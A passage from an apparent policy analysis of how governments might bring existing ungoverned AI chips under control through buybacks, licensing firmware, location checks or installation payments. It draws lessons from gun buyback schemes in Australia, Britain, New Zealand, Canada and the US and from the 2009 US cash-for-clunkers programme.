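Firmware that limits how a chip is used would be much harder to add. Ansari describes a proposal to add logic to the H100's existing counters that would cap the number of operations at the maximum set by a licence. A hostile owner could tamper with those counters, so Ansari would use them in the near term for domestic regulation, where the companies running the chips cooperate.

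If old chips needed licences that expired, a regulator could stop them from running by refusing renewal, much as a petrol car stops without fuel. Gomes suggests that a chip could check its licence without an internet connection. Licensing would bring old chips under control without anyone having to collect them. But an H100 already runs without a licence, and will continue to unless its owner installs firmware that requires one.

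Another possibility is to attach equipment outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes collecting evidence of what a cluster does from the data going in and out, which inspectors could compare with the operator's declarations. Other researchers have proposed network taps, which copy traffic as it passes, and tamper-proof enclosures for existing accelerators. These methods might suit a large data centre that has agreed to inspections, but they do not help with undeclared chips, a problem the fingerprinting proposal explicitly leaves to other work.

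### What a location check can establish

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied ways of locating exported chips. They found timed signals and physical inspections to be the best methods, and judged signals more cost-effective. They prefer a system that uses signals for most chips and adds a small number of inspections.

Even in the best conditions, a timed check could hardly locate a chip more precisely than to within about 20 kilometres, according to the CSET analysis reported in El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). That is usually enough to show that a chip has moved from Singapore to China, but not to distinguish reliably between two data centres in the same city or to show which customer is using the chip. A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet cannot report at all.

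Location software is therefore a partial substitute for a buyback. It could help catch someone who ships old chips abroad, but it would not reveal a company training a forbidden model in the building where its chips are supposed to be. An H100 that reliably reports its location may no longer be worth buying back to prevent smuggling, but it poses about the same risk of being used for secret training runs as before.

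If the university's 64 servers all stop reporting on the same day, investigators still know who had them and where they were. The servers may have broken down or gone into storage, so someone has to visit or telephone to find out. This is one reason to combine timed signals with inspections, although if many servers went silent for innocent reasons, the system would need far more visits than CSET's small number.

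### Why an owner may refuse or undo an update

An owner may have ordinary reasons to refuse an update. Installing firmware on a working cluster takes staff time and may interrupt jobs. A laboratory may not want a program on its servers that sends readings to Nvidia, even if it doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. Governments can object too. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, and that Nvidia denied that they could.

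Licensing firmware requires more of the owner, who has to trust the issuer to keep renewing licences, leave the terms unchanged and keep attackers out of the system. An error could stop a whole cluster. A chip that stops working without a licence would also be harder to sell than an otherwise identical chip that doesn't need one.

Smugglers and their customers have a much stronger reason to avoid the update. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. One is direct acquisition by universities and research institutions. An owner who bought a chip in breach of export controls would invite an investigation by installing software that reports the chip's location, and can avoid this by keeping the chip offline or continuing to use the old firmware.

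Someone could also install the update and then defeat it. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a person with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key. Another machine could then use the key to answer from an approved location while the real chip ran elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead, and in small-scale tests their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. El Español describes a similar experiment that used tiny manufacturing differences to identify Nvidia's H200 chips. Neither result shows how well the method would work across millions of chips of different ages, or against an owner trying to fool it.

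A manufacturer could withhold later software updates or technical support from owners who refuse a firmware update. That might persuade a company that needs both, but a chip doing a fixed job can run for a long time on old software. A legal duty to update would also have limited effect, since officials would have to find a chip before they could check its firmware.

### Paying for installation instead of surrender

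A government could pay owners to install the mechanism and let them keep their chips. Nobody appears to have published a plan for this, so the case given here is a reconstruction. The main attraction is that it should cost less than a buyback, which has to compensate an owner for everything the chip could still earn or do. A payment for installation only has to cover the inconvenience and the owner's loss of freedom.

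At 2025 prices, the university's 512 H100s would have cost about $16 million new. Suppose the university would accept an illustrative $500 a year per chip to run location software. The sponsor would pay $256,000 a year, and the university's research would continue. The same budget could also cover many more chips than a buyback would. But the sponsor would learn only where the chips are, and could not stop anyone from using them.

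The sponsor should probably pay in instalments, because a university that received all the money at once could then remove the software. If the sponsor paid each month only for chips that had reported, the owner would have a reason to keep the software running. Inspectors would still have to visit a sample of sites and check the serial numbers, because an owner with a chip's extracted key could collect payments for a chip that was no longer there.

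This would help with the resale problem, because the payments could continue to the next owner if the university reported the sale and the buyer kept the software. Many legitimate buyers might accept those terms. A buyer who wanted the chips for secret work would refuse, but officials would then know which sale to look into.

Payments could easily go to owners who would have installed the software anyway. Nvidia already requires it of neoclouds abroad, and some other companies will want it to monitor their equipment. The sponsor would add more coverage by paying owners outside Nvidia's requirement, such as universities and ordinary businesses with a few servers. Even among these owners, those who accept may be the least likely to misuse or smuggle their chips.

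Some chips, such as an A100 without location support, cannot take a useful update, so a sponsor can only buy the chip itself. A programme could pay owners to install updates on newer chips and to surrender older ones, which would concentrate the expensive payments where there is no alternative. But the older chips are also the most likely to be near retirement, so the sponsor would run a greater risk of paying for chips that their owners were about to scrap.

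## Whether payment works without a ban: evidence from gun buybacks

A third position is that governments must first make it illegal to keep an ungoverned chip, or at least to keep one without reporting it, and only then pay owners. Supporters argue that a voluntary offer mostly brings in what owners value least. Owners turn in idle and outdated items first and keep the ones in heavy use, while people who want to escape oversight ignore the offer.

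Nobody seems to have published this case in full for AI chips. Scher and colleagues come closest. Their draft treaty backs payment with a duty to report, and they doubt a voluntary approach would give enough assurance. Writers on guns have taken the argument further. Peters (2013), in *Rational Firearm Regulation*, describes Australia's gun buyback as a carrot with a stick behind it, because keeping a banned gun became a serious crime once the buyback ended.

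A ban lowers the price at which a law-abiding owner will sell. Suppose a university gets $15,000 worth of research out of each H100 and could sell the chip for $10,000. Without a ban, a buyback has to offer at least $15,000. After a ban, the university can neither use the chip nor sell it lawfully elsewhere, so it would probably accept much less. A ban lowers a smuggler's price far less, because the smuggler is already breaking the law.

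The main study of the Australian scheme is Reuter and Mouzos's *Australia* (2003). In a comment printed with their chapter, Jim Leitzel argues that compensation can be worth paying alongside a ban even if it removes no more guns than the ban would alone, because it builds public support for the ban. He adds that the US Constitution would presumably require compensation. The disagreement is over whether payment can achieve much without a ban.

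### Australia's buyback of 1996–97

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles, which reload automatically after each shot, along with self-loading and pump-action shotguns. Farmers and a few other groups could keep some of these types. The agreement also required owners to register every gun, show a genuine reason for having it, store it securely and wait 28 days for a permit to buy another.

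Owners in most states had from 1 October 1996 to 30 September 1997 to hand in the banned guns for payment. An expert committee set one national price list at market value, so that owners could not get a higher price in another state. Payments averaged about A$500 a gun. The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) puts compensation to owners at about A$304 million. The states received another A$57 million to run the scheme, or about A$19 for every A$100 that went to owners. The federal government funded the scheme through a one-off increase of 0.2% in the national health insurance levy, which raised about A$500 million.

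Owners had surrendered about 640,000 guns by the deadline. Four states extended the deadline, and the total reached 659,940 by August 2001, according to *What Happens When Guns Are Taken Away*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Ramchand and Saunders, 2021).

Nobody knew how many guns there were before the buyback, so Reuter and Mouzos worked backwards from a 1997 survey, which suggested that about 2.5 million remained. They concluded that the buyback had removed roughly 20% of all guns. Estimates for the banned types range from 40% to 80%, and Reuter and Mouzos think three-quarters is about right. Tasmanian police estimated that owners there had handed in 90% of the banned guns, but the figure may have been only 50% in New South Wales and Queensland, where the shooters' lobby was more prominent.

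In Victoria, a fifth of the roughly 210,000 banned guns handed in, or about 42,000, had never been registered. This is good evidence that a buyback offer can bring in items the authorities have no record of. But these owners also faced a ban, and many had probably just never got round to registering their guns.

Some gun owners came forward without being paid. Along with 155,000 banned guns, people in New South Wales gave up 37,000 unlicensed guns of types that were still legal, for which the scheme paid nothing. A later four-month unpaid amnesty there, in 2001, brought in only 5,772 guns but led owners to register another 72,000. This suggests that a government could learn about many undeclared chip clusters by letting owners report them without penalty and keep them, which would cost far less than buying them.

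The scheme also paid for items nobody had planned to buy, including weapons that had been illegal for years and large quantities of spare parts. An official told the states that the federal government would cover these, without legal authority to do so, and the auditors traced at least A$7.5 million in such payments. The Northern Territory spent more than A$400,000 on 22 aircraft cannons. In Queensland, owners could take a gun off the register by declaring it inoperable. Two dealers sold a substantial number of guns this way, and buyers reassembled them in other states. A chip buyback would need clear rules for spare boards and broken servers from the start.

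### What Australians bought afterwards

The number of registered guns in Australia fell from 3.2 million in 1996 to 2.2 million in 2001, according to Ramchand and Saunders, and was back at about 3.2 million by 2017. *The big melt*, a book chapter on the reforms, describes the same cycle, in which owners gave up a million guns and importers then brought in a million new ones. By 2025 Australians had a record 4,113,735 guns, according to The Straits Times' *Australian government says firearms hit a record high in 2025* (2026).

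For chips, replacing an ungoverned chip with a governed one doesn't count as refill. The imported guns were mostly types that the law still allowed, so they are only partly refill in that sense. Australia's population had also grown, and registered guns fell from 17.6 per 100 people in 1996 to 12.6 in 2016. Ownership had become more concentrated, with the share of people with a gun licence falling from 6.5% in 1997 to 3.6% in 2016.

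However, on 14 December 2025 two gunmen used permitted types of gun to kill 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. They used shotguns and a straight-pull rifle, according to Outlook India's *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme* (2026). A straight-pull rifle has a bolt that the user works by hand in a single back-and-forth movement, so it fires faster than an ordinary bolt-action rifle without being self-loading. New South Wales has since restricted straight-pull rifles. A definition of "governed chip" could become outdated in the same way if manufacturers sell a product that meets the wording of the rule but does most of what the rule was meant to prevent.

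Replacement was slow in Australia partly because the country makes almost no guns for civilians, and yearly imports before the ban equalled only 1–2% of the stock. By contrast, if total AI chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and new chips are still ungoverned, a buyback that removes 20% of the stock loses its effect in about three months.

### A large buyback of low-risk guns

Reuter and Mouzos subtitled their study of the scheme "A Massive Buyback of Low-Risk Guns". Excluding Port Arthur, only about 10% of Australian homicides between mid-1992 and mid-1999 involved a type of gun that the 1996 agreement banned. Even if the buyback had prevented half of those, the homicide rate would have fallen by 5%, which is hard to detect because the rate varies so much from year to year.

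The guns handed in were also not the most dangerous of the banned types. In Victoria, nearly half were small-calibre rifles that farmers use against pests, and almost all the rest were shotguns. The scheme did not cover handguns, which the law already restricted tightly. Handguns' share of gun homicides rose from less than a sixth in 1992–93 to half in 2000–01.

The owners who complied were low-risk too. Of 117 gun homicides in the two years after the reforms, only 11 involved a licensed owner with a registered gun. Illegal dealers in New South Wales charged at least four times the normal retail price for four of the five models on which police had data. Someone willing to sell to a criminal therefore had little reason to accept market value from the government.

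Britain's experience suggests that who owns a gun may matter more than what type it is. After a gunman killed 16 children and a teacher at Dunblane in March 1996, Britain banned nearly all handguns and compensated their owners. Handguns were a high-risk type, used in most British gun crime (excluding airguns). Owners handed in 162,353, and police believed that almost every licensed owner had complied. Gun crime fell at first, but by 2001 it was close to the record level of 1993, according to Leitzel. He warns that the figures are uncertain, since many of the recorded handguns may have been imitations. Still, the ban and buyback did not produce a lasting fall in gun crime, presumably because most of the people committing it had never held a licence.

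For chips, a ban has this problem as well as a voluntary offer. A ban brings in more chips, but the extra ones may also come from universities and ordinary businesses. Governments have to investigate to reach the owners who worry them most, whichever policy comes first.

### Whether the Australian scheme saved lives

Gun deaths in Australia fell after 1996, but they had been falling since at least 1979, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the reforms. Most of them also study the reforms as a whole, including licensing and storage rules.

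Leigh and Neill, in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, came closest to isolating the buyback's effect. They tested whether gun deaths fell further in states where people had handed in more guns per head. Tasmania, for example, collected 6,400 guns per 100,000 people, while New South Wales collected 2,400. They concluded that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80%, and that its effect on gun homicides was less certain.

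The data behind that estimate are thin, because Australia has only eight states and territories. Gun suicides averaged 2.55 per 100,000 people in 1990–95. (Ramchand and Saunders give the units as deaths per million, which looks like a mistake.) The estimated fall was 1.9 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 2.9, which ranges from about a third of gun suicides to all of them. For suicides by all methods, the estimated change was almost zero, but the interval extends from a fall of nearly half to a rise of nearly half.

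Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016) compared national trends before and after the reforms, using data from 1979 to 2013. Total gun deaths fell by 3% a year before the reforms and by 5% a year afterwards, according to Medical Xpress. Gun suicides dropped by about 35% at the time of the reforms and declined faster afterwards. Gun homicides also declined faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

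An earlier study, published by Chapman and colleagues in 2006, shows why the suicide result is open to doubt. After the reforms, the yearly fall in gun suicides steepened from 3% to 7.4%. But suicides by other methods went from rising 2.3% a year to falling 4.1% a year, an even larger change. A ban on rifles is unlikely to have caused that. Something else, such as a national programme to prevent youth suicide, may have reduced both kinds of suicide.

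Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, used death rates from before 1996 to forecast the rates after. Gun suicides were about a third below the forecast, at 1.22 per 100,000 people against 1.85. They found no significant effect on gun homicides or fatal gun accidents. When they repeated the analysis in 2015 with six more years of data, gun homicides were slightly below the forecast (0.22 against 0.24), while non-gun homicides were well below it (1.10 against 1.48).

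Lee and Suardi (2010) used data going back to 1915 and tested for a change of trend in any year. For gun suicides, one test found no change and another found a break in 1987, nine years before the reforms. The 90% confidence interval for that date runs from 1978 to 2001, so the result doesn't rule out a break in 1996. However, Ukert and colleagues applied the method of Chapman, Alpers and Jones to the years before 1996 and found apparent effects on gun suicide between 1991 and 1994, when there had been no reform to cause them.

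The evidence on mass shootings is better. Australia had 13 shootings with five or more victims between 1979 and 1996, and none from 1997 to May 2016. Reuter and Mouzos, with only five years of data, thought chance could explain the gap. Anne Piehl, in another comment on their chapter, put the probability of five years without a mass shooting at 13.5% if nothing had changed. That seems to be an arithmetic error, because she assumes a mass shooting happens in two years out of three, which makes the probability (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. Chapman and colleagues later calculated a probability of one in 20,000 for 1996 to 2018. New Zealand, which had tightened its own law in 1992 but had not adopted the Australian reforms, also went a long time without mass shootings after 1997.

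Ramchand and Saunders conclude that the strongest evidence is consistent with fewer mass shootings, gun suicides and killings of women. They consider the evidence on overall gun homicide weak. Their essay dates from April 2021. When RAND (2026) closed its gun policy project in January, it announced updates to several other resources but not to this essay.

The 1996–97 buyback collected the kind of guns people had used in mass shootings, and mass shootings are the outcome that improved most clearly. It is reasonable to credit the ban and buyback together with part of that improvement. A chip buyback would be much harder to judge because there is no long record of disasters caused by ungoverned chips to compare with later years.

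### New Zealand and Canada

New Zealand banned many semi-automatic guns after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. It then bought them back, with total compensation forecast at about NZ$120 million. The Auditor-General found that nobody could say how well the scheme had worked without better information on how many of the guns existed, according to the NZ Herald. Administration probably cost nearly twice the original estimate.

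Police had estimated that there were between 50,000 and 240,000 banned guns, and owners handed in 57,716, according to *Gun buyback scheme not worth the money spent*, a press release from the New Zealand National Party, the main opposition party at the time. The lower estimate was therefore too low, and if the upper one was right, owners kept three-quarters of the guns. The numbers are equally compatible with a near-complete success, though the party took them as proof of failure. A government should try to count chips before it buys them, and Epoch AI's sales tracing would give it a better starting estimate than New Zealand had.

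Canada has banned about 2,500 makes and models of "assault-style" gun since May 2020, but opened its compensation scheme to all individual owners only in January 2026. Owners can decline the money but must still obey the ban, according to Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada opens the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* (2026). Those who decline have to deactivate the gun at their own expense, export it or give it to the police without compensation. Global News' *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (2026) reports a budget of nearly C$250 million for an estimated 136,000 guns, or about C$1,800 each. A pilot had collected 25 guns, and several provinces resisted the programme.

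Individuals had declared just over 68,000 guns when the window closed on 31 March, about half of the estimate. Businesses claimed another 61,900 in a second round, in addition to more than 12,000 that the government had collected from them earlier, according to Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). Businesses probably responded strongly because they can't sell banned stock to their usual customers. Owners had not surrendered all the guns they declared. In October, Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) put the share handed over at 41%.

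The legal threat behind the Canadian payment has weakened. The Supreme Court agreed in March to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban, and the government extended its amnesty until 90 days after the ruling, which it expects in 2027. An owner who thinks the court will strike down the ban can now wait without risking prosecution, but may lose the compensation. The minister said on 27 October that the buyback was nearing its end (Dhaliwal, 2026, *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*). A legal duty helps a buyback only if owners expect the duty to last, and chip owners with large legal departments would surely challenge one in court.

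### New South Wales after Bondi

The Australian government announced a national gun buyback after the Bondi attack, but the plan stalled over who would pay and how it would work (The Straits Times, *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack*, 2026). Only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have joined. The territory is small, with 23,000 guns (The Straits Times, *Australia’s capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack*, 2026).

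New South Wales now limits most people to four guns and farmers to ten. Since 2 November 2026 it has paid up to A$1,000 for each gun. In the first month owners surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together these are just under 1% of the state's 1.16 million guns, whereas the state's premier has spoken of hundreds of thousands. It is too early to call the scheme a failure, because only six police stations were due to accept guns at the start, according to The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026). The first month's total may reflect a shortage of appointments more than owners' unwillingness to give up their guns.

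The limit lets owners choose which guns to give up, so someone with seven will keep the best four. A limit on the number of chips would have the same weakness, since owners would hand in their slowest. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents largely avoids this by counting capacity, so owners who keep faster chips must keep fewer of them.

A second phase early in 2027 will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable guns. Owners of those guns have good reason to wait rather than surrender them now for A$1,000, so the first phase is even more likely to collect the cheapest guns.

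### Voluntary buybacks in the United States

American cities have run many gun buybacks without an accompanying ban. They usually last for weeks or months and promise anonymity, because people with illegal guns would otherwise stay away. One in the Pittsburgh area paid the equivalent of $50 for a handgun and $25 for a rifle or shotgun, and collected 7,184 guns in eight years.

*Have US gun buyback programs misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2025) used crimes that police forces report to a national database and found no evidence that buybacks reduce gun crime. An earlier version covered 339 buybacks in 277 cities, according to FEE, an advocacy group that opposes gun control.

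The small scale of these schemes explains part of the result. Somerville, Massachusetts, collected 15 guns in 2014, in a city that had issued more than 1,500 gun permits, according to The Journalist's Resource. Reuter and Mouzos calculate that a $100,000 budget would buy 2,000 guns at $50 each, while a city of 250,000 people with the national rate of ownership would have about 200,000 guns.

The schemes also drew guns and owners less likely to be involved in crime. The Journalist's Resource reports that buybacks tend to attract people who have higher incomes, live further from cities and are at lower risk of crime. Reuter and Mouzos cite work by Kennedy, Braga and Piehl, who found many guns in obsolete calibres among those collected, but hardly any of the pistols that young offenders prefer. Piehl, in her comment on the Australian chapter, sees little overlap between the guns that buybacks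 collect and those that criminals use.

The table compares what some of these schemes collected with the law behind them.

| Scheme | Legal duty | Guns handed in | Share of the guns it aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | Ban | About 640,000 | 40–80% |
| Britain, 1997–98 | Ban | 162,353 | Nearly all those of licensed owners |
| New Zealand, 2019 | Ban | 57,716 | At least 24% |
| Canada (individuals), 2026 | Ban, with enforcement postponed | Over 68,000 declared | About half |
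| Somerville, 2014 | None | 15 | About 1 per 100 permits |

This support for putting the ban first is weaker than it looks, because the schemes also differed in price and scale. Australia paid market value in every state for a year, while a typical American city paid $50 at a few events. A voluntary offer of A$500 a gun might have done much better than Somerville's, but none of these cases tests that. On the other hand, Piehl warns that Australia's results would overstate what a buyback could achieve alone.

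She also suggests restricting which guns a buyback accepts, which needs no ban. A buyback generally draws the least risky guns it will accept, so the sponsor can refuse, for instance, old guns and those that don't work. A chip sponsor could pay only for recent models in working order, or only for chips from servers that have run within the past month. This would exclude most of the scrap, but a university's chips would still qualify as easily as anyone else's.

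### How an expected buyback can increase ownership

A buyback can also lead people to buy more of the thing it is meant to remove. Wallace Mullin made this argument formally in 2001, and Reuter and Mouzos give a short version. People deciding whether to buy a gun consider what they could later get for it, and those who expect a buyback have a guaranteed minimum price, which makes the gun cheaper to own. Even a brief scheme can have this effect, because it suggests that there will be others.

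The same reasoning works for chips. Let *P* be the purchase price, *S* the resale value when the owner has finished with the chip, *B* a buyback price higher than *S*, and *q* the probability that a buyback takes place. Ignoring interest, the expected cost of owning the chip is

*P* − (1 − *q*)*S* − *qB*

so the prospect of a buyback reduces the cost by *q*(*B* − *S*). Suppose a chip costs $30,000 new and will resell for $6,000, and the buyer sees an even chance of a buyback at $12,000. The expected cost falls from $24,000 to $21,000. Some buyers who would have rented computing capacity will now buy ungoverned chips. Owners who were about to scrap theirs have a reason to hold on to them until the offer arrives.

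A cut-off date for eligibility prevents much of this, ideally one that has already passed when the sponsor announces the scheme. But buyers have to believe the date will hold, and a second buyback with a later date would undermine that belief. Owners would also need records to prove when they bought their chips, so a chip buyback could hardly offer the anonymity that American gun schemes rely on.

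A ban with compensation has the same problem. People who fear that ungoverned chips will become illegal may hesitate to buy them, because the chips could become worthless. A promise of compensation insures buyers against that loss. A government considering a ban could keep buyers wary by announcing that it won't compensate anyone for chips bought after the announcement.

There seems to be little direct evidence of how large this effect is. The American schemes paid so little that they can hardly have persuaded many people to buy a gun. Data-centre operators would probably respond more strongly to the prospect of payment, because they plan purchases years ahead and pay close attention to resale value.

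### What carries over to chips

A voluntary chip buyback, like a voluntary gun buyback, would probably attract low-risk items, but removing them could affect dangerous users more. A farmer's pest rifle is a poor substitute for a criminal's pistol, so removing the rifle barely affects the criminal. A university's H100 does the same work as a smuggler's, so grey-market buyers compete for the same models as everyone else. Reuter and Mouzos considered whether removing low-risk guns might raise prices and so leave fewer high-risk guns in dangerous hands. They thought this unlikely and found no support for it, but the effect is more plausible for chips because of that competition.

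Gun theft figures give some support to this idea. In South Australia, reported thefts of the most tightly restricted guns fell from 280 in 1996–97 to fewer than 10 in 1998–99, while thefts of ordinary rifles and shotguns rose slightly. Law-abiding owners no longer had the restricted guns, so thieves could not steal them. Stricter storage may explain part of the fall, and some victims may not have wanted to report the theft of an illegal gun. Still, buying the university's chips before a broker does would aim for a similar result.

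The case for a ban applies less easily to AI chips. Most Australians who gave up a self-loading rifle could buy another kind of gun for the same purpose. But almost every AI chip in use today is ungoverned, and owners cannot switch to a model with stronger mechanisms such as metering because none exists. A ban on possession now would shut down most of the industry. A duty to report chips could start much sooner than a ban, and the 72,000 guns registered in New South Wales in 2001 suggest that owners will report what they own more readily than they will give it up.

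Guns also keep working for decades, so a government that waits ten years faces much the same stock at much the same price. Chips lose their commercial value within a few years, so each one costs less to buy back later. A legal duty should also be easier to enforce for chips than for guns, because most chip owners are companies and institutions with invoices, electricity bills and staff who might report a breach. Most gun owners are households, and many keep no records.

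Guns and chips differ most in how many it takes to do harm. One gun is enough for most killings, so a buyback that removes three-quarters of the guns still leaves a determined killer plenty to choose from. A forbidden training run may need hundreds or thousands of chips. Suppose a buyer wants 1,000 H100s, and small owners who might sell hold 10,000. If a buyback removes 7,500, the buyer needs two-fifths of the remaining chips instead of a tenth of the original supply, and will have to approach many more owners, pay more and run a greater risk that one of them tells the authorities. A partial buyback could therefore do more good with chips than with guns, although it would not affect a buyer who already has the 1,000.

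## Whether the items would have been scrapped anyway: evidence from car schemes

A 14-year-old car will be scrapped fairly soon even if no one pays for it, whereas a rifle can last for generations. Chip owners also replace their equipment every few years, so a sponsor could easily pay for retirements that were about to happen anyway. Car schemes offer the best evidence on this problem because governments record which cars people buy, register and drive.

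### The American scheme of 2009

In June 2009, during a severe recession, the US Congress created the Car Allowance Rebate System, better known as "cash for clunkers", to revive car sales and reduce fuel use. Owners who traded in an old vehicle got a voucher of $3,500 or $4,500 towards a new, more efficient one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ran the scheme, and most of the details here come from its report to Congress, *Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Act of 2009* (2009).

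The old vehicle generally had to have an official rating of 18 miles per gallon or less and be under 25 years old. It also had to be drivable, and the owner had to have kept it registered and insured for the whole previous year. These rules excluded wrecks and made it hard to buy an old car just to claim the voucher. A new passenger car had to achieve at least 22 miles per gallon and list for no more than $45,000. The buyer got $3,500 if the new car beat the old vehicle by 4 to 9 miles per gallon, and $4,500 if it did so by 10 or more. The rules for trucks were looser.

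Officials who had run similar schemes in Germany, Texas and California made NHTSA worry that traded-in cars would end up back on the road. So it required dealers to destroy each engine by draining the oil, adding a sodium silicate solution and running the engine briefly. Scrapyards could sell most other parts but had to crush or shred the rest of the vehicle within 180 days.

Congress provided $1 billion for the 2009 "Cash for Clunkers" scheme, and NHTSA expected at most 250,000 trades by November. Dealers used up the money within days. Congress added another $2 billion, and NHTSA closed the scheme on 24 August, four weeks after it began accepting claims. It paid $2.85 billion for 677,842 vehicles, an average of $4,209 each. The vehicles were 14 years old on average, had covered about 160,000 miles, and fetched only $50 to $125 from scrapyards. The rush suggests that many owners would have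 accepted less.

### How many of the sales were extra

NHTSA asked buyers what they would have done without a voucher. Of those who answered, 88% said they would not have traded in their vehicle that month, which implies about 598,000 extra sales. Buyers who would have parted with the old vehicle eventually said they would have kept it another 2.87 years on average.

These answers probably make the scheme look more effective than it was. People filled in the form while accepting a large subsidy, and only 27% responded. NHTSA found that respondents had much the same vehicles as everyone else, but that doesn't show that they could accurately predict what they would have done without the subsidy.

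NHTSA also made a more cautious estimate. It subtracted about 200,000 trades that would normally have taken place that summer, along with sales that buyers had brought forward by less than six months. This left about 346,000. (The report's text puts the sales brought forward at 60,000, but its table gives about 137,000, and only the larger figure roughly fits the total.)

Economists then tried to measure the effect without relying on buyers' answers. Mian and Sufi (2010), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, compared 957 American cities. They counted the eligible vehicles in each city in 2008, before the scheme existed, and divided by the number of new vehicles its residents had bought in 2004. A city with few eligible vehicles could make little use of the vouchers, so its sales give some idea of what would have happened elsewhere without them.

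Car sales followed a similar pattern in cities with many clunkers and cities with few until the scheme began. In August, sales in the cities with the most clunkers were almost 20% above their 2008 average, while sales in the cities with the fewest rose only slightly. Mian and Sufi used such differences to estimate that the scheme produced 340,000 to 380,000 extra sales in July and August.

People in the cities with many clunkers then bought fewer cars than those in the other cities for five months in a row, and by the end of March 2010 this had offset almost all of the extra sales. When Mian and Sufi repeated the analysis with false starting dates in earlier years, they found no rise or reversal as large. The journal version, Mian and Sufi (2012), estimates the extra sales at 370,000 and still finds that later falls offset most of them.

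The Center for American Progress, a think tank that praised the scheme, disputed the claim that it had only brought sales forward. There is some room for doubt, because Mian and Sufi's estimate of the lasting effect by June 2010 is about zero but has a 95% confidence interval that extends to about two-fifths of the initial rise. Their method also could not detect an effect that was the same in every city.

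Li, Linn and Spiller (2013), in *Evaluating “Cash-for-Clunkers”*, subtracted the change in Canadian sales from the change in American sales during the scheme, assuming that the two would otherwise have moved together. They estimated about 370,000 extra sales, which meant that about 45% of the money went to people who would have bought a new vehicle anyway. In an early version of the study, the estimate was 390,000 for July and August but only 250,000 for June to December, because some of the summer's extra sales had come from the months on either side.

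Hoekstra, Puller and West (2017), in *Cash for Corollas*, compared households whose old vehicles just qualified for a voucher with households whose vehicles just missed. The cutoff fell between 18 and 19 miles per gallon, and families on either side of it are probably much alike in other ways. More than half of the subsidies went to households that would have bought a new vehicle during the scheme's two months anyway. The other households had brought their purchases forward by no more than eight months.

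| Study | Comparison | Extra sales in July and August 2009 | How far buyers brought sales forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Buyers' own answers | 598,000 | 2.87 years on average |
| Mian and Sufi | Cities with few clunkers | 340,000–380,000 | Almost all reversed within seven months |
| Li and colleagues | Canada | 370,000 | Partly reversed by December (early version) |
| Hoekstra and colleagues | Households that just missed qualifying | Under 339,000 | Eight months at most |

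The three studies that used a comparison group broadly agree that about half of the sales that summer were extra. They disagree more about what happened next, partly because they cover different periods and use different comparison groups. Li and colleagues' early count ended in December, when sales were still reversing according to Mian and Sufi. A household at the 18-mile-per-gallon limit may behave differently from one with a 12-mile-per-gallon pickup, and Canada's recession may not have matched America's. The Congressional Research Service's *Accelerated Vehicle Retirement for Fuel Economy* reports an even wider range of estimates, from 125,000 to 440,000.

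Hoekstra and colleagues also found that the scheme led households to buy vehicles that cost $7,600 less on average, because they chose smaller and less powerful models to meet the fuel-economy rule. Since the vouchers brought sales forward by only a few months, the industry may have had less revenue than it would have without them. West concludes that two worthwhile goals can undermine each other when one policy has to serve both. A chip trade-in could have the same problem if a chipmaker ran it partly to increase sales. A rule that allowed only modest governed replacements might reduce both risk and revenue.

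### A sale is not a retirement

These studies count new-car purchases because the scheme's main purpose was to stimulate the economy. A chip scheme's purpose would be to remove old equipment, so the studies' results don't apply to it directly.

The finding that 45% of the money went to people who would have bought a car anyway does not mean that 45% of the old cars would have been scrapped anyway. Suppose a family was going to buy a new car that August even without the voucher. It would have traded in its old pickup as usual, and the dealer might have sold the pickup to someone who drove it for another five years. In that case, the voucher caused the pickup to be scrapped even though it did not cause the purchase.

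Owners can also overestimate how long their cars would have lasted. Someone who planned to keep a car for five more years might have seen it break down after one. NHTSA adjusted the survey answers for this, using standard figures on how long vehicles last. The share of vehicles that would have gone within a year rose from 48% to 54%, and the share that would have lasted more than ten years fell from 5.5% to 1.4%. If chip owners are similarly optimistic about old servers, a sponsor that asks how long they would have kept their chips will overestimate what its money achieved.

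*How Targeted Vehicle Scrappage Subsidies Can Reduce Pollution Effectively*, an analysis published by the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that many of the vehicles would probably have been scrapped within a few years anyway. People also tend to drive an old vehicle relatively little in its last years. Scrapping these vehicles slightly early therefore prevented only a modest amount of pollution.

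The clunkers were still being driven, though. Owners in NHTSA's survey had driven them an average of 9,400 miles in the previous year, about two-thirds of the mileage NHTSA's standard figures assume for a new passenger car. The registration and insurance rules probably helped keep out cars that nobody was using.

The benefit of retiring an item early depends on how long it would otherwise have lasted and how much people would have used it, and a count of surrendered items doesn't measure either.

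### What the scheme paid for each tonne of carbon

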